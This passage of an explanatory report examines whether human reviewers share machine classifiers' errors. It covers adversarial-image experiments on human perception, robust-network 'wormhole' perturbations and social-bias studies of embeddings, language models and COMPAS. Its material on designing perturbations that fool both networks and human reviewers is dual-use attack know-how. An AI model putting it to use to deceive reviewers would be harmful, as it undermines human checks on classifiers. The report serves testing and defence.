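| Answers offered | People tested | Less accurate than on clean pictures | Less accurate than on flipped control |
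|---|---|---|---|
| Dog or cat | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

For pets, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on the altered pictures than on clean ones. The flipped control is a more informative comparison, and only 22 of the 35 did worse on the altered pictures than on that control. If the alignment of the perturbation made no difference, 22 or more people would still do worse about one time in eleven. The evidence for an effect comes from the pooled answers, where the difference from the flipped control was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes.

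Elsayed and colleagues found that people with unlimited time were generally not fooled, and that the true class of most altered pictures remained obvious. In an example from the slides for a September 2018 talk by Elsayed, four of the six people who glimpsed one altered picture of a spider called it a snake, but none of 13 people who could look for longer did. The 13 answered an email survey after the experiment, so this was weak evidence.

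The study counts an answer as a mistake if it differs from the original picture's label. This assumes that the perturbation did not turn the dog into a cat, and the claim about unlimited time supports that assumption. If people called the altered picture a cat however long they looked, it would be hard to say that they were wrong. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that common attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures only 32 pixels square, often fool people as well. In those cases, scoring a network against the original labels makes it look further behind people than it is.

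### The 2023 experiments: unlimited time and smaller changes

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report several experiments in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, but the first is the same experiment as in the 2018 study, so it is not a replication. It has the same 38 participants, with 35, 24 and 32 of them on the same three pairs of answers, and the paper's data availability note confirms the overlap. The 2023 analysis adds an estimate that the altered pictures raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control.

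Veerabadran and colleagues also properly tested the claim about unlimited time. Fifty people recruited online told cats from dogs at their own pace, and were wrong on 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of the controls. This 4.6-point gap is at least as large as the smallest gap for glimpsed pictures, so extra time does not remove the effect entirely when epsilon is 32. The researchers accept that part of the gap may arise because the perturbation hides details that people need, which the flipped version would hide less often.

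Their new experiments allowed unlimited time and used much smaller changes, with epsilons of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Participants saw two altered versions of one picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Both versions show the same thing, so the picture's obvious content doesn't help with the choice, and a faint influence can decide it. Nearly 400 people took part in each experiment. Participants used their own screens, so the researchers designed the perturbations to remain effective under rotation, shifting and changes of scale.

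In Experiment 2, the pair might be two versions of a cat image, one altered to look more like a cat to networks and the other to look less like one. The question is natural, but an attack could make a cat more cat-like just by sharpening the image.

Experiment 3 used two versions of a picture of something other than a cat. One had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right. Flipping keeps the strength and texture the same, but one perturbation may still be easier to see. In a further check, the unflipped perturbations did distort the pictures more visibly, but people's choices did not follow the distortion.

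In Experiment 4, people saw two versions of the same image, such as an omelette, one of which networks classified as a cat and the other as a truck. Some blocks of questions asked which version looked more like a cat, and others asked which looked more like a truck. Someone who always picked the sharper or more distorted version would give the same answer to both questions, so the two answers would cancel out. The weakness is that the question makes little sense to a person looking at two omelettes. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

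People still favoured the same version as the networks in all three experiments. Their choices shifted from an even split by 3 to 5 percentage points in Experiment 2 and by 5 to 7 points in the other two. The shift grew with epsilon, appeared for every target class, and was detectable even at an epsilon of 2. It did not come from a few unusual pictures. The simulated retina was not essential, since adding it did not reliably increase the shift.

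Neither omelette is a cat, so the question has no correct answer and these choices are not joint errors. When people saw a single altered picture and had to identify it, they made relatively few errors even at an epsilon of 16. Showing pictures in pairs is a sensitive way to detect a common influence on people and networks, but it doesn't measure how many wrong labels a reviewer would accept.

### How the design can create or hide an effect

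Kappa is 0 whenever one judge gets every picture right or every picture wrong, whatever the other judge answers, so it is no use on a set of pictures that a network always gets wrong. A test must instead measure whether people make more errors, or lean further towards the targeted answer, on altered pictures than on a suitable control.

Short viewing times produce mistakes that a reviewer at a desk would not make. Long viewing times hide an alteration's weak influence on people's judgments when they see one picture at a time, because the subject is obvious. Researchers can test whether people and networks respond to the same features by showing pictures briefly or in pairs. Estimating how many errors a review will miss requires showing reviewers one picture at a time, for as long as they will have at work.

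A large epsilon makes an effect easier to find, but it also makes the alteration more likely to hide something or change what the picture shows. A reviewer may also notice the alteration, and could then reject the image without knowing the right label. How easily people notice an alteration depends on the method as well as on epsilon. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people spotted a majority of altered pictures at an epsilon of 4 or more, and over 80% at 8. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested a newer attack on models that take in both pictures and text. People told to look for alterations flagged only 27.4% of the altered pictures at an epsilon of 8 and 42% at 16. When the same study compared four attacks at an epsilon of 16, people flagged 84% of the pictures from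 one method and about 30% from another. Detection rates should be reported with a false alarm rate, because a person who flags 42% of altered pictures and 42% of clean ones is not telling them apart.

If clean pictures are the only control, any blemish that makes pictures harder to see will look like an adversarial effect. Flipping the perturbation upside down is a better control, but the top and bottom of a photograph often differ, so a perturbation that followed the outline of a dog may land on empty sky, where it covers nothing important. A left-to-right flip is stricter because the two sides of a picture tend to be more alike. It might be too strict for a nearly symmetrical picture, such as a face seen from the front, because the flipped perturbation would still fall on similar features and the comparison would understate the effect. Using a second attack aimed at a different class, as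 in Experiment 4, avoids both problems. The content of the original pictures also needs checking. Elsayed and colleagues removed pictures with large green lawns because nearly all of these showed dogs, and people could have answered from the colour alone.

The answer options matter just as much. With only two, a person who thinks the altered dog looks like a fox still has to say "dog" or "cat", and some of those forced answers will count as successes for the attack. Adding "neither" or "can't tell" would remove the forced answers, but it would also hide the faint preferences that showed up with the paired pictures, since most people would say that neither omelette looks like a cat. A trial of a real review process needs to give participants the same options the reviewers will have, including sending a picture to someone else.

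The model used to compute the gradient can matter more than any of these choices. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial images for the primate brain*, trained a model to predict how 22 face-selective neurons in a macaque respond to pictures. They then altered human faces until the model predicted the responses that monkey faces produce. People saw each picture for a full second. At the highest noise level, they called 24% of the altered human faces monkeys, compared with 3% of clean faces and 2–6% of the control pictures, which included faces altered in the usual way against an image network alone. Only four people saw each noise level, so the 24% is a rough figure. Still, the contrast suggests that attacks built on ordinary classifiers understate how far a better-informed attack could mislead people. The type of classifier also matters. Participants in Veerabadran and colleagues'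 study preferred pictures altered against self-attention networks, which relate distant parts of a picture directly, to pictures altered against convolutional networks, which build up from small neighbouring patches.

Small trials can miss an effect of this size. Twenty reviewers who each judge 50 pairs make 1,000 choices, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points either way, too wide to tell 52% from an even split. The 389 people in Experiment 4 made more than 37,000 choices. Informal demonstrations can overstate the effect. In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) asked the audience which of two pictures looked more like a cat and estimated that 50% more hands went up for the targeted one, a split of about 60 to 40. The experiments had found a shift of only 2 to 3 points at that epsilon. The audience saw only one pair, and people could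 see one another's hands.

Telling participants whether they were right can teach them to resist altered images. Yuan and colleagues rewarded a monkey for giving altered pictures their original labels. Over a month, the share of new altered human faces that the monkey mistook for monkey faces fell from 48% to 10%. An experiment that gives feedback after each picture may therefore underestimate how often untrained reviewers will err.

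### People barely move where networks fail

| Test | Perturbation | Networks | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues, single pictures at a glimpse | Epsilon 32 | Held-out networks fall from 96–100% accuracy to 6–17% | 4–9 points more errors than on flipped control |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, Experiment 4, pairs with no time limit | Epsilon 2 | Held-out network follows the perturbation on 85.3% of trials | Follow it on 52% of trials |
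| Yuan and colleagues, faces for one second | Mean squared error 100 | Image network labels every altered face a monkey | Call 24% of altered faces monkeys |

Guessing alone gives 50% in a choice between two pictures, so the figures for Experiment 4 understate the gap between people and the network. People's 52% is equivalent to following the perturbation on 4% of trials and guessing on the rest. The network's score is equivalent to following it on about 71% of trials. On some trials, people guessed because they weren't paying attention, but the researchers consider this a minor factor.

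They point instead to differences between human vision and these classifiers. People learn from a richer, three-dimensional world, use vision for many purposes besides naming objects, and have brains with extensive feedback connections. In other studies, networks given similar advantages became harder to fool, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it for people. Training on adversarial examples also helps, but leaves a large gap. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four such robust networks whose accuracy falls from 71–80% on clean pictures to 42–62% under attack at an epsilon of only 4.

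The test with single pictures and no time limit is the most relevant to someone planning a review. The attack fooled all ten of its target networks, but people were right on 86.5% of the altered cats and dogs. In the supervision tasks of Shi and colleagues, raters were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet missed. A person is therefore a much more independent check against this kind of attack than on those tasks. The 86.5% may be optimistic for a real review, because the participants did not see the network's wrong label before answering. Reviewers who see that label may be drawn towards it, as the raters were when they saw Sonnet's candidate answers.

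The influence on people is more likely to matter when a decision is close, such as which of two similar photographs looks better. A shift of 2 points is too small to notice in one person's choices but adds up over millions of choices. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that someone might alter a photograph to make a politician look more trustworthy, though their experiments tested only physical categories such as cats, bottles and trucks.

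## Deciding whether agreement on such images means shared perception

In the Google experiments, altered images pushed people slightly towards the answer that networks give. People and networks may recognise objects by the same features, in which case a network's mistakes would help predict what a human reviewer will miss. Alternatively, people may pick up a hint of colour or texture and use it to choose between the answers on offer. Both explanations predict a small effect, so telling them apart requires tests with other images and answer options.

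### Guessing a machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, collected images that other researchers had made to fool networks. Most of their experiments used pictures that showed no particular object, such as a round golden blob that AlexNet, an early image network, labelled "bagel". Participants were told that a machine had labelled each picture, sometimes surprisingly, and were asked to guess its label. Zhou and Firestone recruited 200 people for most of the eight experiments.

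When choosing between AlexNet's label and a random one, people picked AlexNet's 74% of the time, and 98% of participants did better than chance. They also tended to prefer the network's first choice, "bagel", to its second, "pretzel". The pattern held for images resembling television static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with an altered patch in one corner, and 3D objects with altered textures. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines classify even images designed to fool them.

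Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and objected to the scoring. Most of the original results give the share of participants who matched the network more often than chance. With 48 images and 48 possible labels, guessing produces one match on average, so two matches were enough to count a person as agreeing with the network. About 90% of participants passed this test, but so would about 45% of blindfolded ones. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on even half of the images. The average share of matches gives a better idea of how much people and networks agreed:

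| What people chose between | Chance | Average match with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Network's label and a random label | 50% | 74% |
| Network's first and second choices | 50% | 62% |
| 48 labels, guessing the machine's answer | 2% | 10% |
| 48 labels, answering "What is this?" | 2% | 10% |
| Eight static-like images, to match one label | 12.5% | 29% |
| Nine other digits, for an altered digit | 11% | 16% |
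| Two labels, for a photograph with an altered patch | 50% | 73% |
| Two labels, for an altered 3D object | 50% | 60% |

A few images account for much of the agreement. One of them, which the network labelled "chainlink fence", looks like a chain-link fence. On 21 of the 48 images, people did no better than chance.

Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own experiments, in which people chose among four labels for each of ten images, including the network's label. When the other three labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. When the researchers picked three labels that shared a visible feature with the image, the figure fell to 28.5%. For example, the network labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano" with more than 99% confidence, out of 1,000 possible labels. People had to choose among "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and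 "table lamp".

Agreement depended on the choice of image as much as on the choice of labels. It fell below chance when the researchers used images that the network labelled the same way but that people found least typical. The researchers also generated new static-like images and asked people which of three matched a label. People performed at chance overall, and no image was matched significantly more often than chance. Even for images that ten networks labelled alike, people scored slightly below chance when the competing labels shared visible features with the image.

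The look-alike labels are a hard test because the researchers chose them by eye to compete with the network's answer. People could therefore score near chance even if they got something from the image. They could narrow the options to things that are orange and curved, but not tell which one the network had chosen. With random labels, usually only one option is orange and curved, so the same vague impression looks like recognition. This explains both sets of results, and suggests that people were responding to a hint of colour rather than recognising the same object as the network.

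The two teams also disagree about why people can't decipher some images. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in a panda picture with faint changes to every pixel, but they attribute this to the limits of human eyesight rather than to how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that other attacks change an object's colour or pose. People see these changes clearly and still name the object correctly, so eyesight can't be the whole explanation.

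### Guessing an error is not making it

In the experiment with digits, participants might see a 4 that the network had classified as a 7. They had to say which label, other than the original digit, the network had given the image. Someone who answers "7" still knows that the image shows a 4. A reviewer who can do this is a better check on the network, because understanding why it went wrong helps the reviewer correct it.

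In the "What is this?" experiment, people no longer had to guess the network's answer, and they matched it just as often. But they still had to choose one of the 48 labels and could not answer "nothing". Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, and that neither the networks nor their participants could express that difference. As with the two omelettes, there is no correct answer, so people and networks are not making a shared error when they both call a golden blob a bagel. To show that an image fools people, an experiment must use an image with a known correct answer, let people give that answer, and find that they sincerely give another.

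### Patterns that people do not notice

Networks may find a faint change decisive because it carries real information about the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. Suppose there are two classes, coded y = +1 and y = −1, and the feature f is scaled to average zero. In simplified form:

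useful feature: average of y × f(x) > 0

robust feature: average of the lowest y × f(x + δ) an attacker can reach > 0

Here x is an image and δ is any change within the permitted perturbation size. A useful feature tends to be high for one class and low for the other. A robust feature still does this after an attacker makes the most damaging change allowed to every image. Features that are useful but not robust help a network classify ordinary photographs, but they also let an attacker flip its answer. Training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor ears or a tail over any other pattern that predicts "cat" equally well.

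To test whether such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered training pictures until a standard network gave each one a randomly chosen label, then attached that label to the picture. A person would see a dog labelled "cat" or a ship labelled "frog". They trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and 87.9% on a simplified version of ImageNet, compared with 95.3% and 96.6% after training on the original pictures.

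A stricter version of the experiment rules out the explanation that a little visible information about the new label leaked into the altered pictures. It gives every picture of one class the same wrong label, so all dogs are labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible animal would then call real dogs cats. The new network still got 43.7% and 64.4% of ordinary pictures right, so it must have learned from something that people don't see.

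These patterns also explain why an attack made for one network can fool another, since networks trained on similar photographs learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the seemingly mislabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from the pictures were also most often fooled by attacks made for the original network. A second ordinary network therefore adds little protection against such an attack, while a person who doesn't use the pattern adds a lot. On unaltered photographs, the same patterns can let the network be right where a person is wrong.

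The features that networks use and those that people use may partly overlap. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some fragile features respond to tiny patterns that look meaningless alone but are connected to visible ones, so these features may be less alien than they appear. If this is right, it could explain why altered images faintly influence people. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that some adversarial examples have other causes.

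### Images designed with robust networks

Robust networks cannot rely on patterns that a small change would flip, so changing their answers should require changing something people can also see. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) with one standard network and three robust versions of the same design. They used each network to alter photographs, then asked people which of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab, best described the result. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second with no mask afterwards, and people had unlimited time to answer.

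The study limits perturbations by their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Each picture contains 150,528 intensity values between 0 and 1. An L2 norm of 30, spread evenly, would change every value by about 20 levels on the usual 0-to-255 scale, but an attack can concentrate the change where it has most effect. Two unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in L2 norm. Random noise with a norm of up to 30 does not stop people recognising the object.

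At that limit, when changes were designed with a robust network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers chose a target category in advance, people picked it about 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Changes of the same size had almost no effect when they were designed with the standard network or made by blending in a photograph from the target category, so the size of the change cannot explain the result. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

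People still needed a perturbation about twice as large as a second robust network did to show the same level of disruption. Robust training with an L2 limit of 3 worked best, while a limit of 1 produced much weaker effects on people. Networks trained with a limit on the largest single change were less effective than those trained with an L2 limit.

These results are the best evidence that people and some networks share features, and they are hard to explain as lucky guesses among a few labels. They also matter for anyone relying on human review, because an attacker who wants to mislead both the reviewer and the classifier can design the image with a robust network, even if the target classifier is ordinary.

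### Whether the picture still shows the original object

Like Elsayed and colleagues, Gaziv and colleagues score answers against the label of the starting photograph, even though the alteration may have turned, for example, a dog into a bird. One of their results suggests this often happens. When they started from random noise instead of a photograph, people chose the target category 70% of the time. The noise contained no object to misperceive, so the perturbation must have added one, at least well enough for people to pick its category from nine options.

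Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, also observe that large changes designed with robust networks tend to look like the target class. In one example, a frog comes to look partly like a deer. The paper calls an altered image "Oracle-Invariant" if people would still give it the original label and "Oracle-Sensitive" if they would not.

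A limit on the norm cannot separate these two kinds of image. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph using an L2 change of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry using 22. After random noise of the same size, the goldfinch picture still shows a goldfinch. They also prove that finding a distance measure that always matches the true class is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because with such a measure one could label any new picture correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

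*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* estimates how often altering a picture changes its class in a standard test. Its best robust network misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 altered CIFAR-10 pictures. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, then labelled those pictures. The study judged 727 of them invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid pictures, or about 280, the network and most of the people gave the same "wrong" answer. These answers count as joint errors of the most worrying kind under the original labels, but they are probably not errors if judged by what the pictures now show. The counts are approximate because there were so few raters.

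The right ground truth depends on what the reviewer is supposed to find out. Suppose someone alters an X-ray of a bag so that a knife looks like an umbrella. A reviewer who reports an umbrella has described the picture correctly but is wrong about the bag, so the review has failed. A second reviewer would fail too because the evidence is false, so the remedy is to protect the image from tampering.

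Defining the correct label as the one most people give creates a different problem. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines adversarial examples for attacks that are not limited by a norm, such as changes of colour. An altered image counts only if people's most common label for it stays the same, the model gets it wrong, and people barely notice the alteration. This avoids counting a model as wrong when the alteration has changed the image's class. But it also excludes any image that fools most people, so the definition cannot be used to study whether people and models fail together.

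A tester can avoid this circularity by using two groups of people. One group sees the altered pictures under the conditions of the real review. The other sees the same pictures with unlimited time. Both groups can answer "none of these" or "can't tell". If the second group still sees a dog, people in the first group who answered "bird" made a mistake. If the second group also sees a bird, the picture has probably changed class. Gaziv and colleagues showed pictures for at most 800 milliseconds, so we can't tell from their experiment which of these happened.

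### Changes that people see and networks ignore

An attack can also change what people see without changing the network's answer. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits, for example by turning a 3 into a 5. They tested a network that was mathematically guaranteed to classify 87% of test digits correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit, the researchers altered digits so that people read them differently. The network agreed with people on 60% of the examples made by a program and only 12% of those made by hand. It kept its original answer, as guaranteed, when the correct answer had changed. More robust networks disagreed with people more often.

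Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, took this further by altering pictures heavily while keeping the network's answer correct. The objects turn into coloured noise, yet the network still gives the original label with almost 100% confidence. An independent network, standing in for human viewers, recognised only 48.5% of the most heavily altered CIFAR-10 pictures. A pilot with five people also found a gap between human viewers and the original network, but most of the evidence comes from networks used in place of people. Training on ordinary adversarial examples did not prevent the effect.

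Robust networks ignore some of the same image changes that people do. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) generated pictures that differ as much as possible from an original while a network still responds to them in the same way. People recognised the pictures made with a robust network more easily than those made with a standard one. How easily people recognised the pictures also correlated strongly with the accuracy of every other robust network tested, but with that of only some standard networks.

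### Testing networks on images that divide them

If people and robust networks drew the line between categories in the same places, people's answers should be predictable even on unusual pictures. Reznik and colleagues tested this with four robust networks of different designs. They used an image generator to search for pictures that two networks confidently assigned to different categories, such as "lion" and "race car". The search produced 1,008 pictures, covering every pair of networks. Sixty people, ten per picture, then chose between the two categories with no time limit.

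Each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures built to make it disagree with another network, which is no better than chance. The majority answer of the other people who saw the same picture matched an individual's choice 85.0–86.8% of the time, so people saw something fairly definite in these pictures. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, no network matched their choice more than 55% of the time on average.

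The chance-level scores show only that none of the four networks stood out as closer to people than the rest. The two networks compared on each image always gave opposite answers, and people had to choose one of those answers, so every choice matched one network and not the other. The average across the four networks therefore had to be about 50%, however human-like they were as a group. One network could still have scored much higher than the others. In a simulation, a network whose boundaries matched people's scored 85.5–87.9%.

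This constraint does not apply to the results for networks that the pictures did not target. The same four networks matched people 64.6–72.0% of the time on pictures built to divide the other three. Seventeen other robust networks averaged 67.3%, whereas two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, so these seventeen networks were about 35% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and people were about 63% of the way. The search selected pictures that divide robust networks, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary photographs. Networks that scored better on standard tests of robustness did not match people better.

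Reznik and colleagues reconcile this with the strong effects that Gaziv and colleagues found by pointing out that adversarial training keeps a network's answers stable only for images very close to its training photographs. Further away, nothing in the training makes the network divide categories as people do. A robust network can therefore have enough human-like features to generate an image that changes people's answers, and still classify many other images differently from people.

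The choice of networks may explain part of the difference. Reznik and colleagues targeted four networks, all trained with a limit on the largest single change. Gaziv and colleagues found this type of training less effective at producing images that influence people. Nobody has yet run the test with images on which networks trained under an L2 limit disagree.

Comparisons with animal brains also suggest that robustness alone is not enough to establish shared perception. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* reports that networks with similar adversarial training closely resemble one another but correspond poorly to macaque visual cortex. Robust networks that agree may therefore be making the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that a person would agree too.

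### What a tester can infer

To find out whether people will catch attacks on a particular network, a tester only needs to show reviewers images that fool the network and count how many they get wrong. The tester doesn't need to check whether the network also makes the mistakes that people make on other images. The test should include some images that were designed with a robust network and also fool the network in use, because using only images designed with ordinary networks would underestimate how often reviewers can be fooled.

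Before using a network in place of people, for example to predict which pictures will confuse reviewers, a tester has to check agreement in both directions. If people change their answers when the network does, the two share at least one influence. The network may still respond to patterns that people ignore and fail to respond to changes that people find obvious. The tester therefore also needs pictures that people label differently after a change, to check whether the network's answer changes too. The tester can't compute a gradient for people's answers, so finding these pictures takes hand-made alterations, like those of Tramèr and colleagues, or a large set of generated pictures that many people have labelled.

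Some of the pictures should target the network that will be used, since pictures aimed at other networks can miss its particular weaknesses. As with error consistency, the baseline for the network's agreement with people is how often people agree with one another on the same pictures.

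## Checking whether a model and its human reviewers hold the same social biases

A judge has a social bias if someone's race, sex or other group membership changes the judgement when it should not. Most people can see the error when a network labels an altered image of a dog "cat", but a reviewer may find social bias harder to catch because the model may have learned it from people like the reviewer.

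Researchers measure social bias either by changing only the cue to a person's group, such as the name on a job application, or by comparing error rates between real groups. The two methods can give different results. A judge who never learns anyone's race can't react to it, but may still make more errors about one group by relying on something that differs between groups, such as past arrests.

### How people's bias gets into a model

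The most general way for a model to pick up people's social biases is from the text they write. A model that learns which words occur together also learns which names people write near pleasant words and which jobs they write near "he".

A model can pick up reviewers' biases more directly when developers use past decisions as labels. In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a program designed to reproduce the choices of earlier selectors. It matched the selection panel 90–95% of the time, and it marked down women and applicants with names that looked non-European (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988). The program agreed with the panel so often partly because it reproduced the panel's bias. It wasn't a neural network, but training a network on the same decisions would also have pushed it to mark those applicants down.

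Bias can also enter through the choice of what to predict, even if every label is accurate. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examines software that picked patients for extra care by predicting their future health costs as a stand-in for their health needs. A reviewer who checked the predictions against actual costs would have found little wrong with them. But less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated Black patients' needs. At the score that qualified patients automatically, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of automatically qualified patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors had the final say on enrolment, but they corrected only a small part of the bias.

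Raters' preferences can pass into a reward model, which learns to predict the answers people prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire et al., 2025) found that reward models tended to score text in African American Language below matching text in mainstream English. The models also predicted human preferences less accurately for text in African American Language than for text in mainstream English, so the raters' preferences probably don't explain the whole effect.

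### From word associations to language models

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure associations that people may not admit to. Participants sort words as fast as they can using two keys. If they are faster when female names and family words share a key than when female names and career words do, the difference counts as an association between women and family.

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) adapted this test to word embeddings, an older technology that represents each word as a list of numbers. The paper used lists of 300 numbers that a program called GloVe had learned from 840 billion words of web text. Words that appear near similar words get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as vectors, measures their similarity and equals 1 when they point in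 the same direction.

Their Word Embedding Association Test gives each name w a score:

s(w) = average cosine of w with the career words − average cosine of w with the family words

It then compares the two groups of names:

effect size = (average s of male names − average s of female names) / standard deviation of s over all names

Here is an example with four names and invented cosines:

| Name | Career words | Family words | Score s |
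|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Paul | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Amy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Joan | 0.16 | 0.24 | −0.08 |

The male names average 0.06 and the female names −0.02, a difference of 0.08. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.065, so the effect size is about 1.2. The test then regroups the names in every possible way to check whether chance could explain the difference. Four names can form two labelled pairs in six ways, and one of these (John and Amy against Paul and Joan) gives a larger difference than the real grouping. The result is therefore weak evidence, since a random grouping would exceed it one time in six. The real test used eight names per group, which allows 12,870 groupings.

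Caliskan and colleagues found associations in the same direction as in people:

| Association | Effect size in word embeddings | Effect size in people |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant ones | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant ones | 1.41 | 1.17 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 1.81 | 0.72 |
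| Male terms with mathematics, female terms with the arts | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| Male terms with science, female terms with the arts | 1.24 | 1.47 |

The human and embedding effects can be compared in direction but not in size, as Caliskan and colleagues warn, because the "subjects" in their test are words instead of people. The formula also measures how cleanly the two groups separate, not how strong the association is. Dividing every score in the example by ten would leave the effect size at 1.2. The largest possible value is about 2, so the 1.81 for careers means that the scores for male and female names hardly overlapped, not that the embedding is more than twice as sexist as people.

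Some associations are accurate. Across 50 occupations, the strength of the association between a job's name and female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that job. The association becomes a problem when a program uses it to judge an individual. The researchers give the example of a simple program that rates film reviews by adding up how pleasant their words are. It would rate a review lower if an actor's European American name were replaced with an African American one.

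The test is now mainly of historical interest. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a later proof that the test systematically overestimates bias. The test also assumes that each word has one fixed list of numbers, but in later models the list changes with the surrounding words. Researchers therefore devised a version that places the words in template sentences, as *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) explains.

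Researchers can test chatbots for social biases by asking them questions. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to attach one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, to each word in a list. Developers had trained these models to avoid open prejudice, but their answers still followed common stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The models also followed stereotypes when choosing between people. GPT-4, for example, tended to recommend candidates with white-sounding names for supervisory jobs and those with other names for clerical ones.

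Dialect can trigger a bias that a direct question about race doesn't reveal. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave models the same content in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race. The models described speakers of African American English with more negative adjectives than people had chosen for African Americans in any of the surveys used for comparison, which go back to 1933. In hypothetical trials, they convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1%. The later models mostly gave positive descriptions when asked about African Americans directly, because training on human feedback had improved their explicit statements without removing the negative association with the dialect.

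These studies compare models with what psychologists have found about people in general. The people and the models did not judge the same cases, so the results can't show whether a reviewer would catch a particular biased decision.

### People and COMPAS on the same defendants

There is better evidence from criminal justice, where American courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS is a proprietary formula, not a neural network. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) compared it with untrained people on 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The 400 participants each read 50 short descriptions giving the defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record, but not race, and predicted whether the person would commit another crime within two years. Twenty people judged each defendant, and the researchers used the majority answer as the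 human prediction.

Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that the two were about equally accurate, although COMPAS used 137 pieces of information and people had seven. Both also made more false-positive errors about Black defendants, wrongly predicting that someone would reoffend:

| | People, majority answer | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all defendants | 67.0% | 65.2% |
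| Accuracy, Black defendants | 68.2% | 64.9% |
| Accuracy, white defendants | 67.6% | 65.7% |
| False positives, Black defendants who did not reoffend | 37.1% | 40.4% |
| False positives, white defendants who did not reoffend | 27.2% | 25.4% |

Majority votes made people look better than their individual judgments did. In *Do I Look Like a Criminal?*, Mallari, Tan and colleagues (2020) recalculated the false-positive rates for individual participants and found 46.7% for Black defendants and 31.1% for white defendants.

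A second group of participants, who were told each defendant's race, were 66.5% accurate, almost the same as the first group. Hiding race had not prevented the disparity because criminal records differ between racial groups. Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing* reports Dressel and Farid's explanation that conviction records act as a proxy for race.

Different rearrest rates can also produce such a gap, even when a judge treats the groups the same. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Suppose a tool catches 70% of the reoffenders in each group, and 65% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. Its false-positive rates would then be 39% and 24%, about the same gap as COMPAS has. Moore makes the general point in *Data, Algorithms, Fairness, and Justice* that when these rates differ, no imperfect tool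 can have both equal false-positive rates and equally reliable warnings for the two groups. Similar gaps for people and COMPAS are therefore weak evidence that they share a prejudice.

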